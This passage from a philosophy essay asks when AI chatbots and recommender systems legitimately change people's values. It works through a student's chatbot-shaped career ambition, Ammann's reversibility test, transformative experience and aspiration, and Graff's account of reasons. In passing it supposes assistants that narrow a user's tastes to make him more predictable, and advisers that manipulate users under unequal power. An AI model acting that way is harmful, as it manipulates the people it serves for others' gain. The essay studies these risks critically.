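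Aboodi could accept all this and say that Hannah has lost something she cared about, which is bad whether or not we call the change inauthentic. The case of the woman in Hamburg supports that answer. Her values also changed without her noticing, but she laughs when her sister points it out, and nothing seems to have gone wrong. The two women differ in how they react when they find out, which is what matters in Christman's test. An unnoticed shift therefore seems to be a problem, separate from manipulation, only when the person would reject it. Her lack of awareness matters because she can't reject the change until she finds out about it.

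The criticism about culture targets Buijsman and colleagues' claim about who is most at risk. Language models tend to reflect American values (the reply cites Atari and others, 2023), so people from other cultures would be more likely to absorb values that conflict with their own. In the writing experiment described earlier, Indians who accepted an assistant's suggestions did describe their own festivals more as an outsider would. But if only WEIRD cultures care about authenticity, Buijsman and colleagues are offering to protect people from a harm they don't recognise.

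A man raised to put his parents' wishes before his own may not care whether his values are authentic. He could still object strongly if a chatbot made him care less about his parents. He might call that disloyalty, and he could want to prevent it without holding a Western ideal of the self. But he would be objecting more to the change itself than to how it happened, so Aboodi would be partly right about him.

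Some ideas of autonomy also leave more room for him than Aboodi's criticism suggests. Christman requires only that people not be alienated from their families or traditions, not that they be able to leave them. Not everyone in the West prizes self-rule, either. The French philosopher Emmanuel Lévinas thought that being answerable to another person's needs mattered more. Researchers could ask people in Lagos or Jakarta whether they mind how their values change, since that is a factual question.

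### Being able to stop or turn back

Nora Ammann, who writes about risks from AI, judges whether a change in someone's values is legitimate by how far the person determined the process and how far they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. She uses "legitimate" as political philosophers do when they ask whether a government gained power by an acceptable procedure, so a legitimate change can still be a change for the worse.

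In her main example, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening carefully, goes to more concerts and comes to love the music. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Both may be wholeheartedly glad of their new taste. Daniel could have given up at any time, whereas the cult had undermined Elsa's ability to do so.

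By this test, Hannah's ambition seems mostly legitimate. She chose to ask about careers, she could have asked about teaching instead, and nothing stopped her from closing the app. Ammann's test also works better than endorsement when an AI has changed a person's standards, because outsiders can check some of the facts without relying on Hannah's approval, such as whether she had other sources of advice and whether the chatbot discouraged her from using them. But people turn back only if they see a reason to. If the chatbot had changed what she counted as a reason, her freedom to close the app would have protected her less than it seems to.

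Preferences shaped by recommenders are harder to judge. Ammann describes Finley, who has no opinion about jazz until a recommender supplies a stream of videos about it. Within weeks, Finley is obsessed. Like the bluegrass listener, Finley didn't set out to acquire a taste, and the company arranged the videos for its own profit. But neither of them was in Elsa's position. Ammann concludes that Finley's case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, which seems honest but leaves the most common kind of case undecided.

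Some good changes also give people no way to back out. A researcher who spends a winter at an Antarctic station cannot leave in June, and she may come home caring much less about money. Ammann accepts that her test would sometimes rule out changes that many people would welcome. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the button let people back out. She thinks dropping this requirement would risk much worse outcomes.

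In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann applies the test to systems that gain by making people more predictable. For example, an assistant might narrow its owner's tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries. She calls such changes illegitimate because people take no real part in them and because the way an app orders the options it offers makes it harder to change course.

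A researcher who had worked on Carroll and colleagues' simulations disputed the mechanism in a comment, arguing that a system might do better by making someone's wants less predictable if the new wants were easier to satisfy. Tastes may also become more alike as a side effect that no system gains from. And even a company that wanted only the best for its users would face the same problem, because nobody knows how to specify which changes in preference are legitimate. The commenter suggested using natural preference shifts, the baseline discussed earlier. Ammann largely agreed, but added that competition between companies can push tastes in a profitable direction even when no single program is built to do so.

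### Learning what to want

All these tests check for possible problems with Hannah's ambition, but people often need help to form worthwhile preferences. Nobody in her family is a lawyer, and a student with an aunt who was a lawyer would have heard about patent law at fifteen. If the chatbot had kept to the preferences Hannah had in September, it would have helped her compare schools to teach in and told her nothing about a career that may suit her better.

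L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience explains why September's preferences are a poor standard. Some experiences, such as having a child, change people in ways they cannot fully imagine beforehand, and also change what they care about. A man who loves late nights can't decide about fatherhood just by his present preferences, because in three years he may prefer an early walk with his daughter. He can't simply rely on his future preferences either, since he will have them only if he becomes a father. Hannah's choice is less extreme, but five years of legal work will also change what she enjoys and admires.

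Agnes Callard uses the term "aspiration" for the way someone can nevertheless move towards a new value for good reasons. An aspirant only partly understands what is good about something and acts on that understanding to improve it, as Daniel did when he went back to the concert hall. Callard calls such reasons proleptic because they anticipate a value the person cannot yet fully appreciate. If Hannah had to justify her ambition by what she already valued, she would be faulted for learning to value something new, and so would Daniel.

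Aspiration also suggests what a good adviser would do. If Hannah thinks she might like patent law, the chatbot could suggest that she spend a week in a patent office, where she could learn what is good about the job, though she might also find it tedious. If the chatbot only talked about law and praised her for being suited to it, it could strengthen her desire without giving her any experience of the work, and she might learn only to like the idea of the job.

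Neither Paul nor Callard shows that every influence of this kind is good. Elsa's cult could also claim that outsiders can't understand jazz until it has transformed them, and so could a company that profits from whatever its users come to love. A similar dispute concerns AI advisers built around the people their users hope to become. Lang has proposed that such an adviser should reason with its user, encourage her to make the decisions and point out where her stated values and her aims conflict. Queloz objects that preventing the worst abuses should come before helping people to flourish. For Queloz, the worst of these is that such advisers could manipulate their users "under conditions of unequal power" (quoted in Lang 2025, *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*).

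The objection is strong when the company also earns money from the advice. An adviser has to know Hannah's hopes in detail to help her pursue them, and a law school could use the same details to recruit her. This is a reason to control who can use that knowledge and for what, but it doesn't show that Hannah would be freer if nobody had ever mentioned patent law.

### Reasons that fit a life

Another approach is to examine the reasons people act on. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, rejects manipulation as the main complaint about social media algorithms, because standard accounts of manipulation require an intention or attitude that is often missing. Some accounts discussed above do not require intention. Graff argues instead that people must be able to act for normative reasons, meaning considerations that really count in favour of an action, and that these reasons must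 cohere with their commitments and life plans.

Both conditions explain what is wrong when the man with the feud feed watches a tenth clip. If he watches it only because it started by itself, he is hardly acting for a reason. If he watches it because it is funny, he has a reason, but it is not connected to his plan to be asleep by eleven. Graff thinks social media algorithms encourage people to act in both ways and may weaken their ability to recognise good reasons. The argument does not show how often this disrupts people's plans.

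A chatbot can do better here than a feed because Hannah can tell it about her plans. Her reasons for choosing patent law include her degree, her liking for precise language and her debts, so by Graff's standard the ambition looks like her own. But a chatbot can also make almost any career seem to fit. It could tell her that coaching her brother through his exams showed a gift for advocacy, but someone could use the same memory equally well to argue for teaching.

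Graff's standard also depends on which commitments Hannah's reasons have to fit. If they have to fit the commitments she had in September, she cannot change direction without losing some autonomy. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy points out that people can abandon their plans, or act out of character, and still govern themselves. If her reasons have to fit the commitments she has in June, the chatbot may have influenced those commitments along with her ambition. The standard therefore works best for small choices that pull a person away from the life she is already leading, and less well for a choice like Hannah's, which changes what that life will be.

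Good reasons and commitments can also conflict. The encyclopedia describes a woman who concludes that she has an overriding reason to give up her child for adoption but cannot recognise herself in doing so. After a month in a law firm, Hannah might likewise find that every argument for the job was sound but that she still felt like a visitor. If she then went back to teaching, a critic could say that the chatbot had misled her about herself, but it would be just as reasonable to say that it had helped her try something and learn what she wanted.
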